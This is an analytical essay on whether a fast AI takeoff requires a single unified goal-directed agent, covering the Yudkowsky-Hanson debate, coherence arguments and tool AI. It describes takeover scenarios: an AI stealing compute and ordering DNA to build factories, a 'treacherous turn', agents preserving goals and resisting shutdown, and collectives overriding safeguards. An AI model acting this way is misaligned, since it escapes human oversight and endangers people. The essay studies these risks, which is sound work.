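# Whether a fast AI takeoff must be driven by one unified goal-directed agent

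## The claim and the argument it supports

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Much of the worry about such a period assumes that a single AI system will improve itself, pull ahead of everything else, and pursue goals that nobody meant it to have. This scenario comes from the mathematician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and its main critic is the engineer Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A fast takeoff might instead happen with no single system in the lead, or with no system that has lasting goals.

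Whether a fast takeoff must be driven by one unified agent affects what people should prepare for. If it must, the most valuable thing anyone can do is get that agent's goals right. If the leading capability is spread over many systems, it matters more who directs them, how they interact and what people use them for. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) observes that most existing safety methods assume a single powerful system, so if that assumption is wrong, much of the field's work would address the wrong problem.

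Forecasts have also made the question urgent. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) warns that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

### The terms

An AI takeoff is the period between AI systems matching human researchers and leaving them all far behind. A fast takeoff lasts days to a year or so, too short for institutions to learn from mistakes along the way. If it ran from March to October, a legislature that noticed a problem in April would probably still be drafting its response when it was over. Some authors set the limit much lower. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes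 Bostrom's "minutes, hours, or days" and cites a premise of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that refers to weeks or less. A limit of about a year fits current forecasts better, and it is still short enough that correction would come too late, as the argument requires.

A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions to bring about some outcome and adjusts them when circumstances change so that it can still reach that outcome. A delivery robot that fetches the key when it finds a door locked is goal-directed, but one that replays a recorded route and bumps into the locked door is not.

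A unified agent is a system whose parts all serve one set of goals, so an observer can predict its behavior by treating it as a single decision-maker. In a chess program, for example, one part lists moves and another scores positions, but both serve the goal of winning, so an opponent can predict the program's play by looking for the winning move.

Coherence is how consistently a system's choices serve the same goals across tasks and occasions. A purchasing assistant that is careful with its employer's money in one order and wastes it in the next has low coherence. Coherence differs from goal-directedness, since a system can pursue each task tenaciously without pursuing any goal across tasks. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) lists coherence as one of six abilities behind goal-directed agency, along with self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing by results), scale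 and flexibility. On that account, a system could be strong in planning but weak in coherence.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Misalignment comes in degrees, and Thorstad notes that a system that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned, though there would be no need to fear it.

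An instrumental subgoal is something useful for almost any final goal, such as getting resources or not being switched off. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all must stop for fuel. From this, many authors infer that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power. Thorstad separates this inference into the claim that power would help with many goals, which is hard to deny, and the claim that AI systems will pursue it. The second claim does not follow so easily, because an agent may care about other things too, and because the inference depends on treating AI systems as optimisers of goals.

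### The argument in five steps

The dominance conclusion is the claim that in a fast takeoff misalignment outweighs misuse, accidents and structural causes as a source of catastrophe. Misuse is a person turning AI to harmful ends, for instance to engineer a pathogen. In an accident a system fails without pursuing any unintended goal, as when a faulty controller brings down a power grid. Structural causes are pressures that no single actor controls, such as an arms race that ends in war. The argument for the conclusion goes like this:

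1. Progress outruns human correction. AI abilities grow faster than people can notice a mistake and put it right.
2. The lead sits in one system, which becomes so much more capable than the others that none of them can check it.
3. That system pursues goals consistently over long spans, so that what it does this week and what it does next year serve the same ends.
4. Those goals are not the ones its developers intended.
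5. So the system's goals decide the outcome, and the other possible causes of catastrophe matter little beside them.

The claims under test are steps 2 and 3, which together describe the "one unified goal-directed agent". Step 2 rules out rivals. If several systems had similar strength, one might expose or block another, and their owners would have time to react. Step 3 makes the system's errors point in a consistent direction. A system whose errors change direction from day to day can still do a great deal of damage, but it has no project that grows over time and no standing reason to gather resources for one.

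Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, describes the early form of the argument, found above all in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It assumed a sudden jump in the abilities of one AI system. The jump gave that system a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other power could stop it. The jump also ruled out trial and error and allowed for a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and acts on its real goals once it is strong. With gradual progress, people would presumably catch weaker systems trying this and failing. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* likewise includes the decisive advantage of "some superintelligent agent" in the second premise of its reconstruction of the argument.

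A fast takeoff need not involve such a jump. Abilities could climb steeply for a year at several companies at once, in which case step 1 would hold but step 2 would fail. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* tabulates several writers' views, with separate columns for an intelligence explosion (AI progress that feeds on itself), a sudden jump by one project, and a single winner. The entry for the AI researcher Paul Christiano has an explosion but neither of the other two, and the entry for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has an explosion and a single winner but no jump.

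The remaining steps have their own supporters and critics. For step 1, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, while the people in charge think no faster than before. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first bomb test, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Luuk objects that physical experiments take time however intelligent the experimenter is, which would slow any takeoff that depends on new physical technology. The usual arguments for step 4 are that developers reward a stand-in for what they want, as with the tomatoes, and that a goal learned in training can lead to unintended behavior in new situations. Thorstad accepts both points but doubts that either problem produces goals bad enough to cause a catastrophe.

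*The Problem*, an essay that calls for urgent policy action, draws the strong conclusion that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. Forethought rejects a view close to the dominance conclusion, the "all or nothing" view that alignment settles everything else, because a fast takeoff would also bring new weapons and opportunities for people to seize power. The case for ranking misalignment above those other dangers may well depend on steps 2 and 3, although the dangers themselves hardly do.

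Refuting a step would defeat one argument for the conclusion but leave others intact. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, avoids models of utility maximisation, in which an agent does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of value. Thorstad states Carlsmith's premises in terms of misaligned "systems", in the plural.

### Four questions inside one phrase

The phrase "one unified goal-directed agent" combines several claims. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) separates many of them in a map of the disagreements among alignment researchers. Four questions matter most for a fast takeoff, and answering yes to one does not require answering yes to the next.

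Total AI ability might rise quickly because one system improves rapidly or because thousands improve together, and a graph of the total could look the same either way. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes a quantitative model in which human-level general AI can be one unified system or many systems working together. Whether a single system is needed depends largely on a trade-off that Cottier and Shah describe. Separate modules benefit from specialisation, but it takes extra work to share information between them and make sure that each does what the others need.

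Recursive improvement is AI progress that speeds up further AI progress, whether or not any system modifies itself. For example, one model might write better training software, a second might test it, and engineers might use the result to train a third. The third model could then help improve the next one, without any system having rewritten its own code. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to.

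Whether fast progress needs goal-directed behaviour depends largely on how long the goals must last. An AI system that debugs a program for an afternoon adjusts its actions to reach an outcome, so it is goal-directed within that task. Step 3 requires goals that persist across tasks and over months or years, which is a much stronger condition. Cottier and Shah ask whether systems built like unified agents have some worthwhile advantage over other, equally broad systems. If they do, developers may build them even though fast progress was possible without them, and the dangerous design would be likely but not necessary.

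This question is also the hardest to settle by observing a system's behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. A system with unintended goals may also behave well as long as good behaviour serves those goals.

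*Can many bounded parts add up to one agent anyway?* Some groups, such as a well-drilled team, can act as a unit. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) considers whether simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with abilities and goals that none of its members has. In one of its examples, agents whose abilities are individually harmless together override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Someone could answer no to the first three questions but yes to this one, and still accept much of the original picture of a takeoff driven by one agent.

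### Three forms the lead could take

The most capable AI in the world might be a single agent with one memory and one set of goals, which plans and acts as a whole. Steps 2 and 3 describe this form directly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes that takeover scenarios tend to assume it, since they treat an intelligent agent as a "unitary optimizer" with one overriding goal.

A fast takeoff might instead be driven by many instances of one model. An instance is one running copy, with its own task and memory. Salvaggio describes current AI agents as multiple instances that run on the same training, and GovAI expects automated research to work by copying AI researchers and running them in parallel. It is unclear whether such a group counts as one system. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes a future model that starts seventeen instances of itself to improve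 a network, and discusses whether the law should see one agent or seventeen. Shared training gives the instances similar habits, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all. But it does not by itself give them a shared plan, since two copies that work for rival companies can have opposite assignments.

The lead might instead belong to many different components, each a bounded, task-specific part of a larger AI system, such as a program that only designs chips or only checks proofs. On this view, the components have the impressive ability only in combination, roughly as a firm and its suppliers can build an airliner although no single employee can.

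A real system may fit more than one of these forms. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later update to his proposal, Drexler writes that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, whereas language models show that one general technology can supply many services, such as translation and summarising. A set of components may therefore turn out to be instances with different instructions. Both instances and components can form a collective, a group that works towards a shared aim. The fourth question is about when a collective counts as an agent.

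### The seven cases

Seven cases put these questions to work. Three come from the older debate:

- Good and Bostrom's self-improving machine is the single agent in its original form.
- Tool AI is a proposal to build systems that give advice and leave the acting to people.
- Drexler's comprehensive AI services would automate research through many bounded systems, with no agent in charge of the whole.

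The other four are more recent:

- Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, is using AI to speed up its own AI research.
- A set of experiments measures whether more capable models act more consistently.
- *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork of many cooperating agents.
- At Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an incident involved separate agents that had organised themselves.

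## The self-improving single agent

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion. The paper was mostly about brains. Good tried to explain thought in terms of assemblies of neurons, and expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

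Good's argument contains very little of the later picture of a single self-improving agent. His machines design other machines, and he declined to guess what principles the later machines would follow. The argument doesn't require any of them to rewrite itself, share its predecessor's goals, or be the only one of its kind, so it would apply just as well to a hundred design machines in a hundred laboratories.

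### How one system pulls ahead

Yudkowsky replaced the line of machines with a single "seed AI", a system that starts out weak but can improve its own design. He defended the idea in a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). His central argument is that, throughout history, whatever makes the improvements has itself stayed almost fixed. Evolution produced cats and people, but its products have rarely changed how evolution works, though the invention of sex did. Science builds on science, but scientists' brains have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. A program that can rewrite all of its own code would have no fixed part, so its improvements would also make it better at improving itself.

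From there the story runs roughly like this:

1. Programmers build a system that can rewrite parts of its own code, though it is still duller than they are.
2. The new version is slightly better at rewriting, so the next improvement comes sooner.
3. The system moves onto far more hardware by renting or stealing computing power, and every earlier improvement now runs on the larger base.
4. It learns to do AI theory as researchers do, and can replace its own design instead of tinkering with it.
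5. It turns its lead into physical technology. In Yudkowsky's example it works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories.
6. It shuts down or restricts its competitors.

Whether a self-improving agent takes off depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, introduces this question with the first nuclear reactor, started up in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached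 a k of 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

If a system makes itself 10 per cent more capable, and each gain makes possible another of the same size, it will be about 117 times as capable after fifty rounds. If each gain is instead half as large as the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total improvement levels off at about 21 per cent, however many rounds follow.

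Yudkowsky's main evidence for the steeper curve is human evolution. Brain size in the human line grew about fivefold in five million years, and the later steps did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. He also argues that human thinking has many visible flaws, which a designer could correct. Hanson did not see how that followed, replying that anyone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

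Yudkowsky placed one step in the list, protein structure prediction, well into a single agent's self-improvement. AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, largely solved this problem in 2020. It did not rewrite itself, and it had no goal beyond the prediction.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the speed at which a system's intelligence rises as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. At the "crossover" the system begins to supply most of it, and from then on each gain in intelligence also increases the effort. Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff can produce a single winner when it is shorter than the gap between projects. If the takeoff lasts days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. It then has a decisive strategic advantage and can establish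 a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

That reasoning is strong for a takeoff that lasts days but much weaker for one that lasts a year. If two projects begin takeoff three months apart and each takes a week, the leader finishes more than eleven weeks before its rival begins. If each takes a year, the two overlap for nine months, and the gap between them depends on how their abilities grow. If ability doubles every month, the leader stays eight times as able as the follower throughout the overlap.

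Now suppose that growth speeds up as ability rises. In a simple formula for this, ability equals one divided by the number of months left before some date, say month 12 for the leader and month 15 for the follower. The leader starts out 1.25 times as able as the follower. After eleven months it is 4 times as able, and three days before its date it is about 31 times as able. Yudkowsky describes this kind of widening, in which a seven-day lead grows into a technological gulf. But the lead widens like this only if growth keeps accelerating and the gains stay with whoever made them.

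### Hanson's objection

Hanson argued that the gains from self-improvement would not stay with one agent. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to improve a set of tools using those same tools, in secret, until it can take over most industries. Few investors would believe the plan, yet Douglas Engelbart came close to trying it. In the 1960s Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that produced the mouse, a working hypertext system and an early form of video conferencing. The team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. In Hanson's view, useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

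Towards the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to Hanson's models, which he thought treated minds as closed boxes, much like people but cheaper, and left out what would happen once someone redesigned the insides. Hanson suspected that the disagreement was all about how much architecture, the basic design of a mind, matters compared with content, the mass of detail it has learned. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's later book in which the local scenario starts with a small team that has tiny resources by global standards and finds one big innovation in architecture. Such a find could put one project far ahead if architecture matters most, but if content matters most, projects will buy, copy and share content, and the whole sector will grow together.

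Hanson also estimated that an unimportant system would need something like sixty doublings of total capacity to become able to take over the world. Twenty deep insights that each doubled its effectiveness would improve it by a factor of about a million, which would still fall far short. Yudkowsky thought the distance was smaller. He envisaged some years of ordinary work to reach the critical point, then an improvement of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before advanced nanotechnology, with further growth after that.

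The two disagreed much less about speed. Hanson thought that once machines could do the work of human minds, the world economy might double every week to month, instead of taking well over a decade as it does now. That is very fast compared with how quickly any legislature acts. In this scenario, no single system is in the lead, and no system needs goals that extend to the whole economy.

Yudkowsky replied that AI programs of the time had such different designs that they could not exchange what they had learned. Two programs that looked at the same apple would form concepts in what amounted to different languages, so each would find it easier to learn for itself than to import knowledge. He also argued that human-level skill in one demanding field would require most of a general mind, just as no economy can make toasters without being able to make light bulbs. Finally, he argued that combining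 minds does not simply add up their abilities. Four chimpanzees do not equal one human, and a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not equivalent to one scientist who has read everything they have read and can connect it directly.

Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in many styles and then settle on shared standards. He argued that academic researchers had little reason to make their programs compatible, but companies with customers would have one.

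Hanson and Yudkowsky both got important things wrong. Hanson called it pure fantasy that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, but language models were developed in roughly this way. Their data is human writing, however, which fits Hanson's other claim that an AI would have to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated content. Yudkowsky expected progress to come from deep insight into intelligence and dismissed neural networks. He later acknowledged that deep learning had generalised earlier and faster than expected under the view he had defended against Hanson.

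Hanson looks closer to the truth so far on sharing. The leading language models use variants of one design, the transformer, and learn from much the same text. Models from rival companies can also pass work to each other in plain English, which avoids much of the problem with the apple. But a company that keeps its best methods secret also keeps the gains. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting the rapid local jump to take weeks or hours. At that speed, a secret would need to last only a few weeks. When Hanson pointed out that a two-year climb might give the world a year to notice the machine and destroy it, Yudkowsky replied that projects have kept secrets for two years before.

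Yudkowsky later became somewhat more open to a fully global takeoff, which he set out as the opposite extreme from a fully local one. He said that Hanson's point about standards, together with the fast progress of open-source chess programs, made it seem "not completely unthinkable". He still thought the local version more likely, mainly because very large returns on each improvement would produce a single winner whatever the other conditions. His description of the local version also assumes that the winning AI has a design clean enough to spread over more and more hardware and remain one process with coherent goals. In the global version, large systems lack the internal bandwidth for this and split into parts with their own local goals. So even if large returns would produce a single winner, that alone does not show that the winner would be a unified agent.

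Yudkowsky's most durable reply to Hanson works even if no single AI wins. He said it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun each other than that AIs as a group will not outrun people. Human brains cannot import new algorithms, so a fast-growing economy of machines could leave people behind as thoroughly as one machine could.

### Instrumental subgoals

A runaway system might still have no steady purpose. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to expect that it would have one, and Bostrom developed the argument. The instrumental subgoals they describe include self-improvement because, as Yudkowsky summarises the point, almost any goal is easier to reach with more intelligence.

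The subgoal that matters most for unity is goal preservation. An agent that judges every action by how many paperclips will result would refuse to change its own code to care about something else, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. For the same reason, it would try to ensure that its improved versions kept the goal of making paperclips, so its actions next year would serve the same goal as its actions today.

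This explains why a system with a lasting goal would keep it, but not how the system came to have one. A translation program that stops after each document has no goal to protect between documents. Even within a task, subgoals last only as long as the goal they serve. A travel agent program might try hard to get access to a calendar, then have no use for it after booking the flight.

Yudkowsky's own account of the likely course of events raises a further difficulty. In the debate, the default case is an AI whose builders have only a shallow understanding of it. It improves itself haphazardly, and some of the changes may shift its values. Only later does it become clever enough to guarantee that a change leaves its goals alone, at which point the goals freeze. On this account the early part of the climb, including some of its fastest stretches, could take place in a system whose goals are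 still drifting. The feedback from one improvement to the next keeps the process going, and the developers may well be pushing too, since they want a better product. A unified agent would then be something that a fast takeoff produces, and the takeoff could begin without one. (Drexler goes further and denies that rapid progress needs any system that modifies itself.)

Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to remove inconsistencies from their preferences, because inconsistencies waste resources. The best-known argument for that claim is the money pump.

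### The money pump

An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its preferences run in a circle, and each is strong enough that it will pay a dollar to swap the worse item for the better. It starts with A, and a trader makes three offers:

| Offer | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Why it accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | It prefers C to A | $1 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | It prefers B to C | $2 |
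| 3 | B and $1 | A | It prefers A to B | $3 |

The agent now holds A again and is three dollars poorer. Each trade was an improvement by the agent's own standards, but the sequence left it worse off by those standards, since it would surely rather have A and the three dollars. The trader can repeat the sequence until the agent runs out of money.

The pump works on an agent that considers each offer separately. An agent that knows exactly these three offers are coming can reason backwards. Accepting the second offer would lead it to accept the third and return to A. Since it prefers C to A, it should stop at C, having paid only one dollar for the improvement. Decision theorists have devised longer schemes that also take money from some far-sighted agents, but the three-step version shows only that circular preferences are costly for an agent that does not look ahead.

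### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the central result in this area in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley lists them, the theorem's four assumptions are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity:

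- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It never lacks a view.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- *Independence.* If it prefers L to M, it also prefers a mixture of L and N to a mixture of M and N in the same proportions.

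If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, then there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when

Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ under L and qᵢ its probability under M. The agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of u weighted by probability. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

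Suppose an agent prefers a trip to Rome to one to Vienna, and Vienna to staying at home. It is indifferent between Vienna for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of Rome and a 30 per cent chance of home. If Rome has a utility of 1 and home 0, Vienna has a utility of 0.7. The agent would therefore give up Vienna for an 80 per cent chance of Rome, otherwise staying at home.

The theorem takes consistent preferences as given and shows that one function can describe them. The coherence argument adds two premises, that an agent breaking one of the axioms will sometimes lose something for nothing, such as money to a trader, and that very capable agents will not leave such losses in place. Its conclusion is that very capable agents will satisfy the axioms and act as maximisers of expected utility. In Yudkowsky's version, strong enough optimisation should remove any inconsistency that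 people could have predicted.

### Replies to the coherence argument

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is too easy to satisfy. For example, a robot that twitches forever and does nothing else perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the universe in which the robot twitches at every moment, and 0 to all others. A similar function exists for any behaviour, so knowing that a system maximises some utility function is not enough to predict whether it will seek resources or resist being switched off.

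A common answer is to let the utility function depend only on what the agent holds and how much money it has. The agent in the table then fails the test, because its own choices took it from A back to A with three dollars less, and no such function can rise at every step of a circle. With this restriction, coherence does rule out some behaviour. But someone has to supply the restriction, and it already assumes that the system cares about outcomes of a certain kind. Shah's point still holds in the sense that an observer cannot learn from the theorem which things a system cares about, or whether it cares about anything beyond its next move.

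Katja Grace replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that a system that already cares somewhat about the world loses things it cares about through its inconsistencies, so both the system and its owners have a reason to repair them. This seems right as far as it goes, and it suggests that the pressure towards coherence is strongest where one owner bears the losses and can see them. A company will soon correct a purchasing program that overpays on every second order. It has no such reason to correct a writing assistant that is terse with one customer and wordy with another, because nobody loses anything by it.

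Thornley's objection is to the axioms. Safety researchers had long thought that certain theorems showed that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following a strategy that is worse than another available to it. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley, writing as EJT, denies that any theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention such strategies, and an agent can violate completeness without ever falling into a money pump.

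For example, suppose an agent has no preference between a week at the coast and a week in the mountains. This is a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, because it still has no preference when the coast comes with free breakfast, whereas an indifferent agent would take whichever option included the bonus. The agent does prefer the coast with breakfast to the coast without. Its preferences allow it to swap the coast with breakfast for the mountains, and then the mountains for the coast without breakfast. If it makes both swaps, it ends up worse off than when it started.

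Thornley proposes that an agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down the coast with breakfast, so it refuses the final swap. It cannot end up worse off in this way, even though it still has no complete ranking for a utility function to represent.

Some critics objected to the title, saying that Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result links sensible-looking conditions to utility maximisation, and that this is what most people mean by a coherence theorem. That dispute is largely about the term "coherence theorem". A more serious objection is that the rule makes the agent behave increasingly like one with complete preferences. For example, once it has turned down the coast with breakfast, it acts as though it ranked the mountains above the coast without breakfast.

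Gaps in a system's preferences can also leave it worse off. Suppose a system cares about both money and time but has no rate of exchange between them. It receives two offers. One saves $100 but takes an hour, and the other saves ten hours but costs $10. Each offer improves one thing and worsens the other, so a system that considers them separately may refuse both. A system with a fixed rate of exchange could accept both and come out $90 and nine hours ahead. This gives designers some reason to close the gaps, but not a compelling one, because a system that considered the offers together could accept both without a general rate.

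Developers may also want some gaps in an agent's preferences. An agent with no preference between continuing to run and being switched off would have no reason of its own to prevent shutdown. If such agents can be competent and hard to exploit, great ability does not mathematically imply a single fixed measure of value, and whether an agent has one depends on its design.

A system can also be incoherent when each of its parts is coherent. For example, three components might decide by majority vote, with one ranking A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group has the circular preferences in the table, and a trader can keep charging it to swap one option for the next. If the components share a budget, whoever funds it will want a better way of deciding, but if they belong to three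 companies, there may be nobody who can impose one.

### Long tasks and persistent wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), Soares reaches a similar conclusion without any axioms. He argues that the skill needed to finish long and difficult projects is more or less the same thing as wanting, defined purely by behaviour. In this sense, a system wants something if it keeps finding ways around obstacles to getting it, regardless of what is going on inside the system.

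Suppose a system has nine months to design and produce a new chip. In February a supplier fails. In April a test shows that the design overheats, and in June a customer changes the requirements. Nobody could have written a plan that covered all of this beforehand, so to finish, the system must notice each problem, work out how it affects the chip, and find another way. Developers who train systems to complete such projects are therefore training them to steer towards distant results, even if they don't think of it that way. The system may also learn to steer towards results other than the ones they had in mind, which is how Soares connects the argument to misalignment.

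This is the most persuasive of the three arguments because it starts from something customers will pay for. Many companies would like a system that can finish the chip, whereas hardly anyone wants to buy one because it satisfies the independence axiom. The argument also fits the distinction between pursuing a goal within a task and pursuing one across tasks, since wanting that comes from the ability to finish the chip could end when the chip is done. Soares treats whether a system's various wants will eventually merge into one overall goal as a separate question. Experiments that measure the consistency of capable models' behavior bear on that question more directly than reasoning about chips does.

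This is less reassuring if a system can pursue one project for nine months. Its goal could then last most of a fast takeoff, which starts to blur the difference between "within a task" and "over long spans". If the project is AI research, its subgoals would include more computing power and fewer interruptions. A temporary goal could then meet much of what step 3 of the argument for misalignment requires.

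The wanting may also belong to a system of many parts rather than to a single machine. Large engineering firms finish projects that last longer than most of their staff stay. They keep going because they have plans, budgets, lists of open problems and managers who ask about those problems every week. A long AI project could work similarly, with one component that tests the chip, another that finds suppliers and a shared record of what remains to be done. This system would pass Soares's behavioural test even if no component kept any memory of its work from one day to the next. Soares's argument shows that something in the system must keep track of the goal and respond when events get in the way, but whether that is one agent depends on how people build the system.

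### One coherent system, or several

The three arguments concern step 3. If they all succeed, a sufficiently capable system will protect its goals, avoid cycles of trades that lose money and persistently pursue distant results, but so will its nearest rival. Two companies could each train such a system in the same year, with conflicting goals, and neither the theorems nor the arguments of Omohundro and Soares would favour one over the other. None of them shows that there will be only one such agent, so the case for step 2 has to come from the dispute with Hanson over whether growth keeps accelerating and whether improvements spread before the leader can use them.

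Several coherent agents might check each other, but they might also agree to cooperate. Yudkowsky suggests that machines could inspect each other's source code to learn whether a partner will keep an agreement. They could not inspect people this way, and might leave them out of the agreement. Hanson thought this unlikely, because the machines would depend on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves. He argued that it would be hard to get rid of the humans who live under those institutions without damaging the institutions too.

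## Tool AI: advice without action

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that general AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky was challenging writers who describe a single self-improving agent, who usually assume that a very capable AI would act on its own conclusions. He made the argument in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a critique of the institute where Yudkowsky worked. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part.

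In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, using a fixed body of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the action's likely effects along the way and other actions that scored well. Programmers can build a tool rather than an agent wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. Karnofsky thought they nearly always could, since almost all software of the time could run as a tool, and he said a tool should be the default picture of general AI.

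Karnofsky's tool is partly goal-directed because it ranks actions by their consequences, but it doesn't carry them out or adjust them when circumstances change. If someone asked it how to get a parcel through a locked door, it would print an instruction to fetch the key and then stop. If the key was missing, it would do nothing more until someone asked again. The tool has no goal that outlasts the question, so it has no reason to gather resources or protect itself between questions.

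An AI tool that only gives advice can still be part of a goal-directed system if a person keeps consulting it. After each failure, the person types in what went wrong, the tool suggests another step, and the person tries it. The person supplies the persistence, and much of the appeal of tool AI is that the lasting goal is a human one. But a short program could also ask the questions and carry out the answers, which would turn the tool into an agent.

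Karnofsky thought his design allowed self-improvement. A tool could take part in a process that improved its code for a set number of rounds and then ended, leaving a better tool. If more data would help, the tool could display a proposal for collecting it. People could gradually drop the checks that had proved unnecessary.

### Whether the search is already dangerous

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the proposal sounded safe mainly because it was described in English. Karnofsky had also sketched it as a program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it and reports the best action. Yudkowsky listed four parts that nobody had explained how to build: one that understands what the user wants, one that predicts consequences, one that finds good plans without checking them all, and one that explains the result. An agent would need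 much the same parts, so a mistake in them could spoil a tool's advice as easily as an agent's actions.

Finding a plan can be very hard even when checking it is easy. Anyone can check whether a list of moves solves a Rubik's Cube, but researchers took about thirty years to show that twenty moves are always enough and sometimes necessary. Yudkowsky inferred that a tool able to beat people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, which would make it much less like a route planner.

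Explaining the plan may be harder still. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm by reading it that the protein would fold as predicted. But people can often test a proposal they don't understand. A laboratory can make the protein, check its shape and try it on cells. Testing helps much less with a plan that takes effect everywhere at once, such as a reform of the banking system.

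Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that a powerful search may return a solution that nobody thought to forbid. In one of his examples, an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without some of the usual parts. It produced what was in effect a radio receiver, which picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The program scored designs only on their signal, so a circuit that picked one up from outside could score as well as a circuit that generated its own.

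Bostrom also worried that a tool that plans its own search might find that extra computing power would help, and take steps to get it before displaying any results. To do this, the tool must be able to act on its intermediate results as well as search. Designers can withhold that ability, though doing so reduces the tool's performance.

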